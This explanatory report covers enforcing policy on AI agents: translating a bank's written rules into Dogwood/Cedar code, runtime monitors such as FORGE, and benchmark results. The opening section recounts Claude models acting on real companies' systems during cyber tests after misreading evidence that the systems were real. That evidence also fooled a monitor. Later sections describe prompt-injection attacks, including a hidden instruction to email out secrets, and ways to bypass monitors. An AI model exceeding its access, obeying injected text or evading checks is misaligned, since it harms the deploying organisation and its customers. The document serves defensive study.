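A rule can also depend on what the agent believes about its situation, in which case the agent itself asserts the fact. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the models connected. Whether their actions were acceptable depended on whether the systems were real, and only the models' own judgement settled that.

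The models saw considerable evidence that the systems were real but tended to dismiss or misread it. One recognised its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. No prompt had listed the systems that were in scope. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the same model individual tool results from the most serious incident, without the history, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The evidence was therefore clear enough to recognise, but the model in the middle of the task had a reason to interpret it differently. One type of monitor that Anthropic tested would have missed this incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated.

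Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and believes that cutting the test environments off from the internet, as was intended, would have prevented the incidents. If R2 doesn't apply during tests, the agent shouldn't decide for itself whether it is in a test. A bank can apply the same principle on a small scale by giving the test version credentials that reach only fictitious accounts, so that no real money moves if the agent is mistaken.

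### Facts that software guesses

The checker has no field with the answer to R5, even though the rule looks as exact as R1, so it relies on a detector that searches the text. According to AWS's *Example configurations, results, and scores*, the detector returns the type, position and confidence score of each item it finds. The translated rule blocks the filing if the highest score is at least 0.2, the default. In practice, the bank therefore enforces the rule "Do not file a dispute whose description scores 0.2 or more".

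Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other. Suppose that the bank has 1,000 old descriptions, 20 of which contain a Social Security number, and runs the detector on them. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Threshold | Descriptions with a number that R5 blocks, of 20 | Harmless descriptions that R5 blocks, of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 19 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 10 |
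| 0.8 | 12 | 1 |

At a threshold of 0.2, R5 stops only 4% of harmless filings, but these make up two-thirds of everything it stops because so few descriptions contain a number it should catch. A typical mistake would be stopping a customer's filing because it includes a nine-digit loan reference. At 0.8 that filing goes through, but eight numbers that R5 should have caught end up in dispute files. Only a better detector would reduce both errors at once.

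The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The bank can't undo a disclosure once someone has read the file, which favours a low threshold, but a false block can leave the customer without a dispute case. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* recommends choosing the threshold by comparing scores from real traffic with human-labelled samples.

A guess can also change from one run to the next. In *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, Jinno (2026) sent the same violent sentence in Japanese four times to another of Amazon's detectors, also set at 0.2, which blocked it three times. Jinno suspects the score was fluctuating around the threshold. Four attempts are far too few to establish a rate, but if a detector blocked a text at random three times in four, an agent that sent it three times would get it through at least once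 58% of the time, and R5 doesn't limit attempts.

Sometimes the bank can look up a fact instead of guessing. It has its customer's Social Security number on file, so `file_dispute` could search the description for that exact number, with or without hyphens. This search would be nearly error-free for the most common case, the customer's own number, and the detector would still check for other people's numbers, such as a husband's.

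### Facts that arise later or in another session

The bank may find out weeks after a refund that the customer did make the charge. No source can supply that fact in time, but the bank can make less depend on it by issuing a provisional refund and keeping the right to take the money back. It can then delay the irreversible step, making the refund final, until the merchant has replied.

It can also keep records to check once the fact arrives. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) proposes writing one ledger for each agent run, before anyone knows which policies will matter, and using it to check later policies without rereading the whole run. If a merchant proves that one refund was fraudulent, the bank's staff could go back and check the caller's other refunds.

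Facts from other sessions already exist when the checker runs, but it can only see the current session. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* recommends a new session for each conversation, or one lasting session ID per user where a limit has to hold across conversations. With one ID per customer, R3's total includes the transfers from all of that customer's chats.

The drawback is that the checker then applies the other rules to the longer history too. Under R2, an identity check from a different chat would count, provided it was for the same account and less than 15 minutes old. This helps a customer whose connection dropped, but also a thief who has her password and opens a second chat just after she has passed the check. The bank can avoid the conflict by keeping sessions short for R2 and enforcing R3's total in its transfer system, which also records transfers made at a branch.

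Histories can also get mixed up or disappear. If callers don't have to log in to the gateway, everyone who sends the same session ID shares one history, so one customer's refunds can use up another's allowance. When someone adds or changes a rule that depends on history, AWS ends the open sessions, and new ones start with no history. A customer who moved $50,000 in the morning could move another $50,000 after a small correction to R4 at noon.

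Even a complete history may not reveal a harm that someone has deliberately spread across several steps. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) uses test cases whose earlier steps look just like legitimate work, so the fact that would show the harm doesn't exist until the last step.

### Sources for the bank's six rules

| Rule | Facts needed | Source | What can make them wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
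| R1 | Time of the call; refund amount | The engine's clock; the `amount` argument | The bank means local time, or the tool counts in cents |
| R2 | A successful identity check for this account in the past 15 minutes | Recorded result of `verify_identity` | An impostor passed the check; a different person is now using the session; the agent asked for the transfer before the result came back |
| R3 | Total transferred in the past 12 hours | Session history and the `amount` argument | Transfers from other sessions or a branch are missing; a rule change has emptied the history |
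| R4 | Number of refund attempts on this account in the past hour | Session history and the `account` argument | The agent names an account that the charge doesn't belong to, and the tool doesn't notice; the caller starts a new session |
| R5 | Whether the description contains a Social Security number | A detector's score, with a threshold of 0.2 | The detector flags a loan reference or misses a number written out in words; the score varies between runs |
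| R6 | Refund amount; a supervisor's approval of this charge in the past 30 minutes | The `amount` argument; recorded result of `request_approval` | The supervisor had a smaller sum in mind, or approved without looking |

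## Translating written rules into code and checking the translation

Once the bank has settled the wording of its rules and found the facts they depend on, someone has to turn the rules into code. A programmer can do this by hand, which AWS considers reasonable for a small set of rules. For longer documents, AWS offers a tool that uses a language model to translate the prose into Dogwood. But the model may write code that runs without errors and enforces a different rule from the one in the document.

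### Amazon's translation pipeline

The translation tool needs the policy document and a schema, which lists the agent's tools with the arguments they accept and the values they return. Software generates the schema from the agent's list of tools, so the finished rules use the same names as the agent's calls, such as `amount` or `charge_id`. AWS advises removing background and explanations from the document first, because the tool translates text rather than summarising it.

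The translation has four steps:

1. The model splits the document into atomic rules, each about a specific tool or set of tools. A paragraph that requires approval for large refunds and an identity check for transfers becomes two rules.
2. It sets aside the rules that Dogwood can't express, such as the ban on wire transfers on weekends. If it tried to translate this one anyway, it might produce a valid rule about something else, perhaps the time of day.
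3. It translates the remaining rules into Dogwood, using the names in the schema.
4. Dogwood's compiler checks whether each translation follows the grammar of the language and whether every name in it exists in the schema. If a rule refers to `context.input.sum`, for example, the compiler rejects it because `issue_refund` has no argument called `sum`. The model then gets the error message and tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

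The bank gets back two lists. One contains the rules that passed, each next to the sentence it came from. The other contains the rules the tool set aside, which the bank has to enforce in some other way or leave to people.

### R2 and R6, line by line

This is AWS's translation of R2, which requires an identity check before a transfer, with the meaning of each line next to it:

| Line of code | Meaning |
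|---|---|
| `permit ( principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"initiate_transfer", resource )` | This is a permission. The brackets specify who may act, what they may do and what they may do it to. The words `principal` and `resource` stand there without conditions, so the permission covers any caller and any target, but only the action `initiate_transfer`. |
| `when temporal {` | A condition begins here. The word `temporal` means that it concerns the session's history as well as the current call. |
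| `formerly within 15m AgentCore::Action::"verify_identity"::response{` | The engine looks for an event at any time in the past 15 minutes. The event must be a `response` from `verify_identity`, which means that the check ran and returned a result. |
| `input.account: context.input.account,` | Two accounts must be the same. The first is the account in the earlier identity check, and the one that starts with `context` is the account in the transfer that the engine is now deciding. |
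| `output.verified: true` | The identity check must have succeeded. |
| `}` and `};` | These close the description of the event and the condition. |

R6, which requires approval for refunds above $500, is a prohibition with an exception:

| Line of code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `forbid ( principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"issue_refund", resource )` | This is a prohibition on `issue_refund`, again for any caller. |
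| `when { context.input.amount > 500 }` | It applies only to refunds above $500, so a refund of exactly $500 needs no approval. There is no `temporal` because the amount is in the current call. |
| `unless temporal {` | The exception begins here and depends on the session's history. |
| `formerly within 30m AgentCore::Action::"request_approval"::response{` | The engine looks for a result from `request_approval` in the past 30 minutes. |
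| `input.charge_id: context.input.charge_id,` | The approval must be for the charge the agent now wants to refund. |
| `output.approved: true` | The supervisor must have agreed. |
| `}` and `};` | These close the event and the exception. |

If the model had left out the `charge_id` line, the compiler would still have accepted the code, because it would follow the grammar and use only names that exist. But an approval for one charge would then allow a large refund of any other. Likewise, without the `account` line in R2, an identity check for one account would permit transfers from all the others. AWS warns that validation does not confirm that a rule means what its author intended, and leaves that judgement to the document's owner.

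### How permissions and prohibitions combine

A set of rules may be wrong even if each rule is correct. Dogwood is default-deny, like Cedar, and allows a call only if at least one `permit` applies to it and no `forbid` does.

In AWS's translation, R1 is a `permit` with two conditions: the time must be between 9:00 and 17:00 UTC, and the amount must be at most $2,500. Suppose that the agent requests a refund at 11:00 and has made no other attempts on the account, so that R4 doesn't matter:

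| Refund | Does R1 permit it? | Does R6 forbid it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | Yes | No, because it is not above $500 | Allowed |
| $800 without approval | Yes | Yes | Denied |
| $800 with approval | Yes | No, because the exception applies | Allowed |
| $3,000 with approval | No | No, because the exception applies | Denied |

The engine denies the second and fourth refunds for different reasons. It denies the $800 refund because R6 forbids it, and the $3,000 refund because no rule permits it, even though none forbids it.

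This difference matters when the bank adds rules. Suppose it later writes "The agent may issue refunds to business customers", and the tool translates this into a `permit` for `issue_refund` with no limit on time or amount. A business customer with a supervisor's approval can now get a $3,000 refund at three in the morning. R1 is unchanged and still valid, but it no longer limits these refunds. A `permit` can add to what the agent may do but can't restrict it, so the word "only" in R1 held true only until another rule permitted refunds.

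The bank can make "only" permanent by writing R1 as a prohibition:

```
forbid ( principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"issue_refund", resource )
unless { context.system.now.toTime() >= duration("9h")
      && context.system.now.toTime() <= duration("17h")
      && context.input.amount <= 2500 };
```

It also needs a plain `permit` for `issue_refund`, because a `forbid` with an exception doesn't permit anything. No later permission can then raise the limit or extend the hours.

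R2 has the same weakness, though it is easier to overlook. The bank's sentence is a prohibition ("may not start a transfer unless"), but the translation is a `permit`. If someone adds the harmless-looking rule "The agent may move money between a customer's own accounts", those transfers no longer need an identity check. R3 would still apply, since AWS translates it as a `forbid`.

Splitting a rule can also change its meaning. AWS gives R1 as an example of a sentence with two requirements, and the translation rightly keeps both in one `permit`. If the first step of the pipeline had produced one `permit` for the hours and another for the amount, meeting either would have been enough, so the first would have allowed a $40,000 refund at noon. Two prohibitions don't have this problem, because either one can block a call.

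The six rules also permit only refunds and transfers, not the agent's other three tools, so the engine denies every call to `verify_identity`. According to AWS, the session log then records an `error` instead of a `response`. R2 requires a `response`, so no caller can satisfy it and no transfer can run. For the same reason, nobody can obtain the approval that R6 requires. R5 forbids some dispute filings, but without a `permit` for `file_dispute` the agent can't file any, so customers who report a wrong charge don't get a dispute case.

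The translation isn't at fault. The bank wrote the document for human staff, who don't need a sentence telling them that they may check a customer's identity. The bank has to add three permissions, of which this is the first:

```
permit ( principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"verify_identity", resource );
```

The bank would probably discover the missing permissions on the first day, when every transfer failed. An overly broad permission is more dangerous because customers have no reason to complain about it. So whenever someone adds a `permit`, the bank should review every other rule for the same tool.

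### Checking what the code means

Since the compiler can't compare code with its author's intention, the bank needs other checks. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe a set of them for FORGE, a system that enforces rules written in Datalog, a logic language from database research. They want a translation to have two properties. Coverage means that at least one formal rule represents each relevant requirement in the prose. Faithfulness means that the requirement a rule claims to encode justifies that rule. The pipeline tests for both in several ways:

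- It numbers the clauses. The pipeline first rewrites the policy as a numbered list of atomic requirements, and each Datalog rule carries the number of the requirement it came from. It is then easy to find requirements without a rule and rules without a requirement. But a rule can carry the right number and still be wrong.
- It translates the code back into prose. A model receives a rule and its number, but not the original sentence, and describes what the rule does. The pipeline then compares this description with the original. Someone who has already read the sentence is more likely to read ambiguous code as its author intended.
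- It checks the code's assumptions against recorded runs. If a rule looks for a field that the tools never return, it never applies, and no error message reveals this.
- It compares the code's decisions with those of a model judge. The team records the agent working without enforcement. For each action that the code would have to decide, the judge reads the written policy and the conversation so far and gives a verdict. The team revises the code until it agrees with the judge everywhere, except where they conclude that the judge was wrong.

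The second check would help with the faulty version of R6. A model that saw only the code might write, "The agent may not refund more than $500 unless a supervisor has approved a charge in the past 30 minutes." The bank's sentence requires approval "of that charge". A compliance officer can spot this difference without knowing Dogwood.

To test the whole process, Palumbo and colleagues translated the airline policy from τ²-Bench five times. They developed each translation using recordings from ten tasks, then enforced it on three other tasks, with five attempts at each. The agent succeeded in an average of 89.3% of attempts. Two of the translations scored 100%, as did a handwritten policy, and the worst scored 66.7%. Five translations from an earlier version of the pipeline averaged 85.3%.

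All ten translations had agreed with the judge on every recorded decision, so full agreement didn't guarantee a correct translation. In the main test, seven of the eight failures came from one task, in which the code blocked a cancellation that the airline allows. The code's main mistake was to accept a cancellation only if the customer gave a reason that travel insurance covers, such as illness. The airline's policy requires such a reason only from customers who rely on their insurance, and it also allows cancellations on other grounds.

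The recordings couldn't reveal this mistake because they contained three attempts to cancel a booking, and the judge had rejected all three. A rule that blocked every cancellation would have matched the judge's decisions. A bank that checks R6 this way therefore needs recordings of an $800 refund with approval and one without.

Another weakness, which Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge, is that the judge was the same model as the translator, so the two would agree if they misread a sentence in the same way. The test was also small, and a rule that allowed too much would have lowered the score only if the agent had tried something forbidden.

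### Other ways to translate rules

In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026), a language model fills in a form for each sentence of the written rules. The form records who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and under what condition. The model doesn't write any code. An ordinary program with fixed rules turns the forms into a policy, so the same form always produces the same result.

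*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues at IBM, 2025) describes a method in which a model writes a Python function, called a guard, that runs before a tool does. The model first collects the policy passages that concern the tool and writes example requests that comply with or violate them. It turns these examples into tests, writes the guard, and revises it until it passes the tests or the attempts run out.

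In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) generate Cedar code and check it in two ways. Cedar's own tools find syntax errors, contradictions and rules that can never have an effect, and a language model judges whether the code reflects the original text.

*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. A model writes a formal specification of the policy, then a program that checks the agent's behaviour, then a proof that the program's verdicts always match the specification. People then only have to read the specification.

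| Method | What the model writes | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habib and colleagues | A form for each sentence | 714 sentences from the requirements of health-record, course-registration and conference systems | 95.7% of the translations were faithful to their sentence |
| Zwerdling and colleagues | Python guards | 61 tests, written by people, for six of an airline agent's tools | The guards passed 75% of the tests on average |
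| Mondl and colleagues | Cedar | Recorded runs of a medical-records agent | They measured how much the code blocked, not how often it was right |
| Bhat and colleagues | A specification, a program and a proof in Lean | 114 telecom tasks from τ²-Bench | The agent completed 83.77% of tasks, against 32.17% without checks |

The results don't show which method is best, because each team measured something different. The 95.7% figure is the closest to a direct measure of accuracy, but it includes translations with minor problems, such as a slightly too general name. Only 77.0% had no problems. Habib and colleagues marked the translations themselves, with help from a language model, although they hid which system had produced each one. Their form also can't express quantities, so it couldn't represent the limits in R1, R3, R4 or R6.

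Their work is more useful to the bank as evidence about back-translation. A program turned each finished rule back into an English sentence, and a model checked whether the source sentence stated that rule. This check and a few simple automatic ones flagged 75 of the 714 sentences for a person to review. They caught 26 of the 31 sentences with a real error, along with 24 that had a minor problem and 25 that were correct. A reviewer could therefore find most of the errors by reading about a tenth of the document.

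In a separate test on 120 rules, the team replaced a specific resource with a broader one, such as a patient's ID number with the patient's whole record. Checks that the policy was well formed found 11 of these errors, while back-translation found 109. But in three of the five real errors that back-translation missed in the main test, the policy had lost a condition. R2 and R6 consist mostly of conditions, so the bank shouldn't rely on back-translation alone. Adding a judge from a different model family may help. The team's second judge found only 24 of the 31 errors, but the two judges together missed only four.

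In IBM's tests, the guards passed 82% of the time when people picked out the relevant policy passages by hand, and 75% when this step was automated. GPT-4o found 77% of the relevant passages, and it did worse when the researchers added unrelated policies to the document. A passage that the model misses never becomes code. Zwerdling and colleagues point out that an expert can delete an irrelevant passage more easily than notice a missing one, so it is better for this step to include too much. The guards failed more often on requests they should have allowed than on those they should have blocked, because some contained faulty code and crashed before giving an answer. A bank using them would see legitimate requests blocked.

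The IBM guards still helped substantially on 22 tasks where the customer asks for something the airline forbids. They raised the agent's success rate on a single attempt from 45.0% to 68.5%, and the share of tasks it completed successfully in all ten attempts from 22.7% to 50.0%. The models in these tests are now old, and newer ones would probably write better guards.

The results of Mondl and colleagues are the hardest to interpret. They translated into code an 88-rule policy for medical records by Hong and colleagues, who had enforced 23 of the rules by hand. Depending on the setup, the new code blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues present this as better coverage of the policy, but code that blocked every change would score 100%, and the high rates include ordinary tasks that weren't designed to cause trouble. The rules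 responsible for the most blocks required the agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before making a change. The benchmark predates the policy, so its tasks may give the agent no reason to take these steps. A model also copied some of the rules from Hong's code instead of deriving them from the written policy. Judging the translation would require knowing how many of the blocks were correct.

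### What a proof leaves for people to confirm

Lean can rule out some mistakes completely. If the specification of R6 requires approval for the same charge and the program doesn't compare the charges, Lean will reject any attempt to prove that the program meets the specification. A proof covers every possible refund, whereas a test covers only the refunds that somebody thought of. But if the specification itself leaves out the charge, Lean will accept a proof that the same program meets it, even though the program is wrong.

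Bhat and colleagues found a mismatch between a written telecom policy and the tasks it governed. The policy allowed the agent to add at most 2 GB to a customer's data plan, but the tasks required exactly 2 GB. A proof that a program enforces "at most 2 GB" would be valid but would not help. Checks based on the policy alone raised the agent's success rate from 32.17% to only 42.11%. It reached 71.10% after the team added rules based on the agent's recorded mistakes, and 87.70% with a further check on what each customer's request required. People had validated these Python checks. The Lean versions came close to this result, so writing correct code was a smaller problem than finding the right rules.

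A vague policy can also produce checks that are too strict. One of the team's other benchmarks lists failures to avoid, such as calling a tool before obtaining "the necessary information", without specifying which information is necessary. The checks generated from this list were cautious and stopped some legitimate work.

*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) measured how often errors come from the specification. The system uses floors and ceilings to describe what a Cedar policy should do. A floor is a set of requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling is a limit on what it may allow. If R1 were the bank's only rule about refunds, the floor and ceiling would both be the set of all refunds of up to $2,500 between 9:00 and 17:00.

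The system calculates these floors and ceilings from small pieces that a reviewer approves, each stating one requirement, so the reviewer doesn't have to write the limits. If the document doesn't say whether a list of permitted cases is complete, the system prompts the reviewer to say. For R1, the answer would establish whether the bank means "only". A language model then writes the policy, and a solver, a program that reasons about all possible requests at once, compares it with the limits. If the policy allows too much, the solver returns an example of a request that should have failed. With the later permission for business customers, this might be a $3,000 refund. The example shows that the model has to tighten the policy rather than loosen it.

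The team tested the system on 200 written requirements for which they had separately built reference policies. In 178 cases (89.0%), the system's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the reference, compared with 132 (66.0%) when the same model wrote the policy directly. The system finished 197 policies, and the solver confirmed that all of them satisfied their floors and ceilings. Nineteen of these were still wrong, all because of mistakes in the floors or ceilings. In most of the nineteen, a floor required the policy to allow something that the reference forbids.

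Vatsa and colleagues haven't yet evaluated the system with human reviewers, so the test doesn't show how many of these mistakes a person would have caught. The test also concerns Cedar, which checks only the current request. Four of the bank's six rules depend on the session's history, so the bank would need another way to check those parts.

Some errors enter the vocabulary before any rule is written. In one of the team's examples, a musician lets her band download an album. If the schema records only that a user has the role "band member", members of every other band can download it too. The rule, the floor and the ceiling all use the same term, so no later check can reveal the mistake. R6's schema similarly leaves the amount out of approvals, so no specification based on it can refer to the amount.

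A reviewer at the bank therefore needs to see more than each sentence next to its code. The four refund decisions are useful too, because any supervisor can say whether an approved refund of $800 should go through. The bank could add a harder case where the supervisor approves a charge after hearing that the customer wants $600 back, and the agent then refunds $2,000. R6 allows this, and the translation is correct. If the supervisor objects, the bank has to change the approval tool and the sentence before changing the code.

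## Checking each action with code before it runs

Even a perfect translation of R6 protects nobody unless software runs it after the agent requests a refund and before the refund tool starts. That software is the runtime monitor. FORGE, the Datalog system built by Palumbo and colleagues, is worth examining closely because it takes into account what may have influenced an action as well as the action itself.

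### One email through the monitor

In the main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a document from an outside vendor. The document contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an outside address, an attack known as prompt injection. The agent needs its email tool for legitimate work, so the deployer can't remove it. Instead, the deployer writes a narrower rule that blocks any email to an outsider if the email depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data.

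FORGE applies the rule like this:

1. It records events. A thin layer of software around the agent's program logs every message, tool call and tool result. There are seven in this run: the system message (v0), the user's request (v1), a call to read the vendor's document (v2), the document's text (v3), a call to read a secret internal file (v4), that file's contents (v5), and a call to `send_email` with an outside address (v6).
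2. It links the events in a graph. An arrow from one event to another means that the first may have influenced the second. A language model receives the whole conversation each time it runs, so its output gets an arrow from every earlier message. The email therefore depends on v3 and v5, whether or not it quotes either of them.
3. It intercepts v6, suspending the call before any email leaves.
4. It collects the facts. Here they are that v6 would send something outside, v3 is untrusted, v5 is sensitive, and v6 depends on both. FORGE also checks the credentials of whoever the agent is acting for. It waits until the graph contains everything that v6 depends on, since a late entry could otherwise hide the secret file.
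5. It runs the rules on these facts and gets a verdict.
6. It blocks the email and returns an explanation to the agent, with the suggestion not to email outside addresses. The agent can then go on with the rest of its task.

In Datalog, `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". Step 5 uses these rules, along with two for `HasSecret` that work in the same way as the two for `Tainted`:

| Rule | Meaning |
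|---|---|
| `Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).` | An event is tainted if it is untrusted input. |
| `Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, e'), Tainted(e').` | An event is also tainted if it depends on a tainted event. |
| `Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).` | Block an action that sends something outside, is tainted and may contain a secret. |

The second rule refers to itself, so it can follow a chain of any length. If one agent writes a note based on the vendor's document and a second agent writes an email based on the note, the email is still tainted. A `Deny` overrides an `Allow`, as in Cedar. If the rules produce neither, FORGE applies the default the deployer chose.

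FORGE can't detect whether the model used the secret file, so the graph deliberately includes an arrow wherever it could have. A missing arrow could let a leak through, while an unnecessary one only risks a false block. As a result, an agent that has read both files can't email any outsider for the rest of the conversation. The graph is more precise when several agents work in parallel, because what one agent reads doesn't affect whether another can send an email unless something passes between them.

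Palumbo and colleagues tested this rule on an agent running GPT-4.1-mini, using a hidden instruction that posed as a compulsory compliance audit. When the only protection was a written instruction not to leak data, the agent emailed top-secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials. With FORGE, the agent made six attempts to send them across five trials, and FORGE blocked them all. A harmless internal email went through each time. Five trials with a small model are limited evidence, but they show how a monitor can prevent a leak even when the agent follows a malicious instruction.

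### The guarantee and its two conditions

FORGE guarantees that an action never runs if the rules deny it, provided two conditions hold. The monitor must intercept every relevant action before it takes effect (complete mediation), and the facts it uses must be true (faithful observation).

The first condition depends on how the software is connected, and it is easy to break by accident. FORGE covers the tool calls of several common agent frameworks and requests made through two widely used Python web libraries, but a program that opened a raw network connection would bypass it. AWS runs its checks in a gateway, which can govern calls to tools, other agents and models, but only if the agent sends them through the gateway. If a programmer at the bank gives the agent a direct connection to the refund system because it is faster, refunds made that way are no longer checked against R1, R4 and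 R6, and no error message appears.

The bank can guard against this by keeping the refund system's password away from the agent. FORGE can add a credential to a web request after approving it. If the bank stores the password only in FORGE, a request that bypasses the monitor arrives without the password and fails.

The second condition covers the missing and false facts discussed earlier, as well as a timing problem. If one step in the agent's program starts several tasks at once, FORGE may check an action before recording everything that led to it.

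Even when both conditions hold, the guarantee is only as good as the rules. In the airline policy that Palumbo and colleagues wrote for FORGE, the agent may not change a booking until the customer has confirmed. But the code accepts a confirmation from anywhere in the conversation, even one about something else, so after a customer agrees to one change, the agent can make another without a new confirmation.

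The guarantee also doesn't cover what the agent writes in its final answer. In one simulated attack, an attacker hides text meant to make a travel agent recommend a particular hotel. The agent can do this without calling any tool, so FORGE has nothing to intercept. The bank's rule against investment advice has the same problem.

A deployer can treat a reply as an action and check it before delivery, as the same team did with a group of personal assistants. A manager's assistant asked a man's private assistant when he was free, and a rule forbade giving reasons in the answer. The first draft mentioned doctor's appointments and dinner with his parents, so FORGE blocked it. The assistant then wrote a second draft from only the rejected answer and the objection, without the private notes, which made it hard to add new details. The second draft gave only the days and times. A language model decided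 whether each draft gave reasons, so FORGE guarantees only that replies flagged by that model are not sent, and the model may fail to flag a reply that breaks the rule.

### Task success with and without enforcement

Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-Bench, with four attempts at each task. Every agent had the written company policy in its prompt. In half the runs, FORGE also enforced a Datalog version of the policy.

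| Tasks | Model | pass^1 without FORGE | pass^1 with FORGE | pass^4 without FORGE | pass^4 with FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| Airline | GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% | 34.0% | 62.0% |
| Airline | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5% | 81.0% | 76.0% | 68.0% |
| Retail | Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.4% | 89.0% | 77.2% | 78.9% |
| Retail | GPT-5.2 | 82.9% | 86.0% | 64.0% | 67.5% |
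| Retail | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 87.5% | 87.3% | 74.6% | 77.2% |

On average, enforcement raised single-attempt success from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. Blocking some of an agent's actions can help it succeed because wrongly cancelling a flight ruins the task for good. If the software stops the cancellation and tells the agent why, the agent can still do the right thing.

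Some of the differences in the table are due to chance. FORGE blocked something in only two of Gemini's 50 airline tasks, and Gemini's entire drop on pass^4 came from the other 48. GPT-5.2 solved 14 more airline tasks on all four attempts with FORGE than without, but a net four of those came from tasks where FORGE blocked nothing.

The tasks where FORGE blocked something are more informative. On the 33 such airline tasks, counting each model's tasks separately, single-attempt success rose from 38.6% to 69.7%. On the 72 such retail tasks, it rose from 74.0% to 82.3%. FORGE blocked 246 calls across both. The most common reasons were that the agent had skipped a lookup or confirmation, the booking or order wasn't eligible, and the agent had got a charge or refund wrong, for example by adding bags nobody had asked for. After a block, the agent still completed the task in 76.5% of airline runs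 and 82.4% of retail runs.

These success rates miss some of the benefit because the benchmark doesn't score every rule. In 17 of the retail runs without FORGE, agents looked up products before identifying the customer, and 13 of those runs still got full marks. The code prevents these early lookups, but the score doesn't improve.

Both companies' policies also require the agent to make only one tool call at a time, but nobody had put this rule into code. On the airline tasks, agents broke it in 34.5% of their tool-calling turns without FORGE and 34.0% with it, so enforcing other rules evidently didn't make them more careful about this one.

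A separate test used a system of five kinds of agent that assesses the side effects of drugs, using a US Food and Drug Administration database of drug labels. An agent must register and get approval in each new session before it queries the database. In 15 trials without enforcement, agents made 40 unauthorised queries, with at least one in every trial. In 15 trials with FORGE, it blocked all 40 unauthorised attempts, and the agents then got approval and carried on. The final answers were correct in all 30 trials. Approval was close to a formality, because the message after a block told the agent to keep asking until it succeeded. The test is good evidence that code can enforce an order of steps, but it did not assess whether a supervisor would make good decisions.

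The checks take almost no time. With 32 agents running at once, the median decision took 0.72 milliseconds, measured from the agent's side. Adding the checks raised the average time of an airline run from 67.1 to 70.7 seconds and its cost from 25.7 to 26.6 cents, while the time for retail runs stayed about the same. The drug system slowed down more, from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds per trial, and its cost rose from 5.9 to 7.1 cents. Most of the extra time and money went on running the model again after a check blocked an action.

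### The cost to honest users

The results are much less favourable on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in what the agent's tools return. Palumbo and colleagues ran 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacked ones five times each with GPT-4o. In all the runs below, the software repeated the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results, which is itself a mild defence.

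| Additional defence | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A model picks the permitted tools from the user's request | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, tracing where each argument came from | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |
| FORGE, blocking consequential actions after any untrusted input | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |

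The strictest policy, which is close to the one in the email example, makes the agent nearly useless for ordinary work. The finer policy allows an action after the agent has read something untrusted if, for example, the recipient comes from the user's request or the deployer's records. Under this policy, the agent completes nearly twice as many harmless tasks and is about as safe. But success on harmless tasks is still only 62.5%, compared with 83.7% with no additional defence, so about a quarter of the tasks that would have succeeded now fail.

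The benchmark also counts some attacks as successful when the agent only tried to carry them out. Excluding these, ten of the 4,745 attacks succeeded under the finer policy, and all ten were the hotel recommendation that FORGE can't intercept.

Under the finer policy, FORGE blocked something in 151 of the 485 harmless runs, and the agent completed only 36 of those (24%), compared with 76.5% on the airline tasks. This is probably because the airline blocks mostly stopped mistakes, so the agent could still take a correct action, while here they often stopped what the user wanted. For example, a customer might upload a plumber's invoice and ask a bank's agent to pay it. The plumber's account number appears only in the invoice, which is untrusted, so the agent won't find a permitted source for it however many times it retries.

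The bank could solve this case by asking the customer to confirm the payee in its app, but each such solution takes more work and can introduce new gaps. For example, a request to delete the largest file doesn't name the file, so the policy identifies it from the file listing and permits the agent to delete only that one. But if the agent lists the files again after the deletion, another file is the largest, and the policy would permit deleting that too. The team had to add a second rule that blocks the deletion if any listing in the conversation shows a different file as the largest.

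GPT-4o dates from 2024. Fewer of these attacks would probably succeed against a current model, so blocking actions would help less. A current model might also find more permitted ways to finish a task, so blocking would stop fewer harmless tasks. In the table, letting a model pick the tools already removes most of the successful attacks. Going from there to the finer FORGE policy lowers the attack success rate by about two more percentage points, but it also lowers the share of harmless tasks completed by another 11 points. That trade-off may be worthwhile for payments to strangers, but hardly for looking up a balance, so it makes sense for a bank to use the strict rules only for actions that are hard to undo.

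### Rules about sequences of actions

FORGE's language has no built-in notion of time, so a rule like R4 needs extra code to keep track of timestamps. Dogwood has operators for this purpose. According to InfoQ, its interpreter first works out from the log whether a condition about the past holds, then passes the answer to Cedar, which makes the decision. The main operators are:

| Operator | What it establishes | Use at the bank |
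|---|---|---|
| `formerly` | Whether a matching event happened within the window | R2 and R6 |
| `since` | Whether something has remained true since an earlier event | An approval that covers one refund only |
| `count` | How many matching events there were | R4 |
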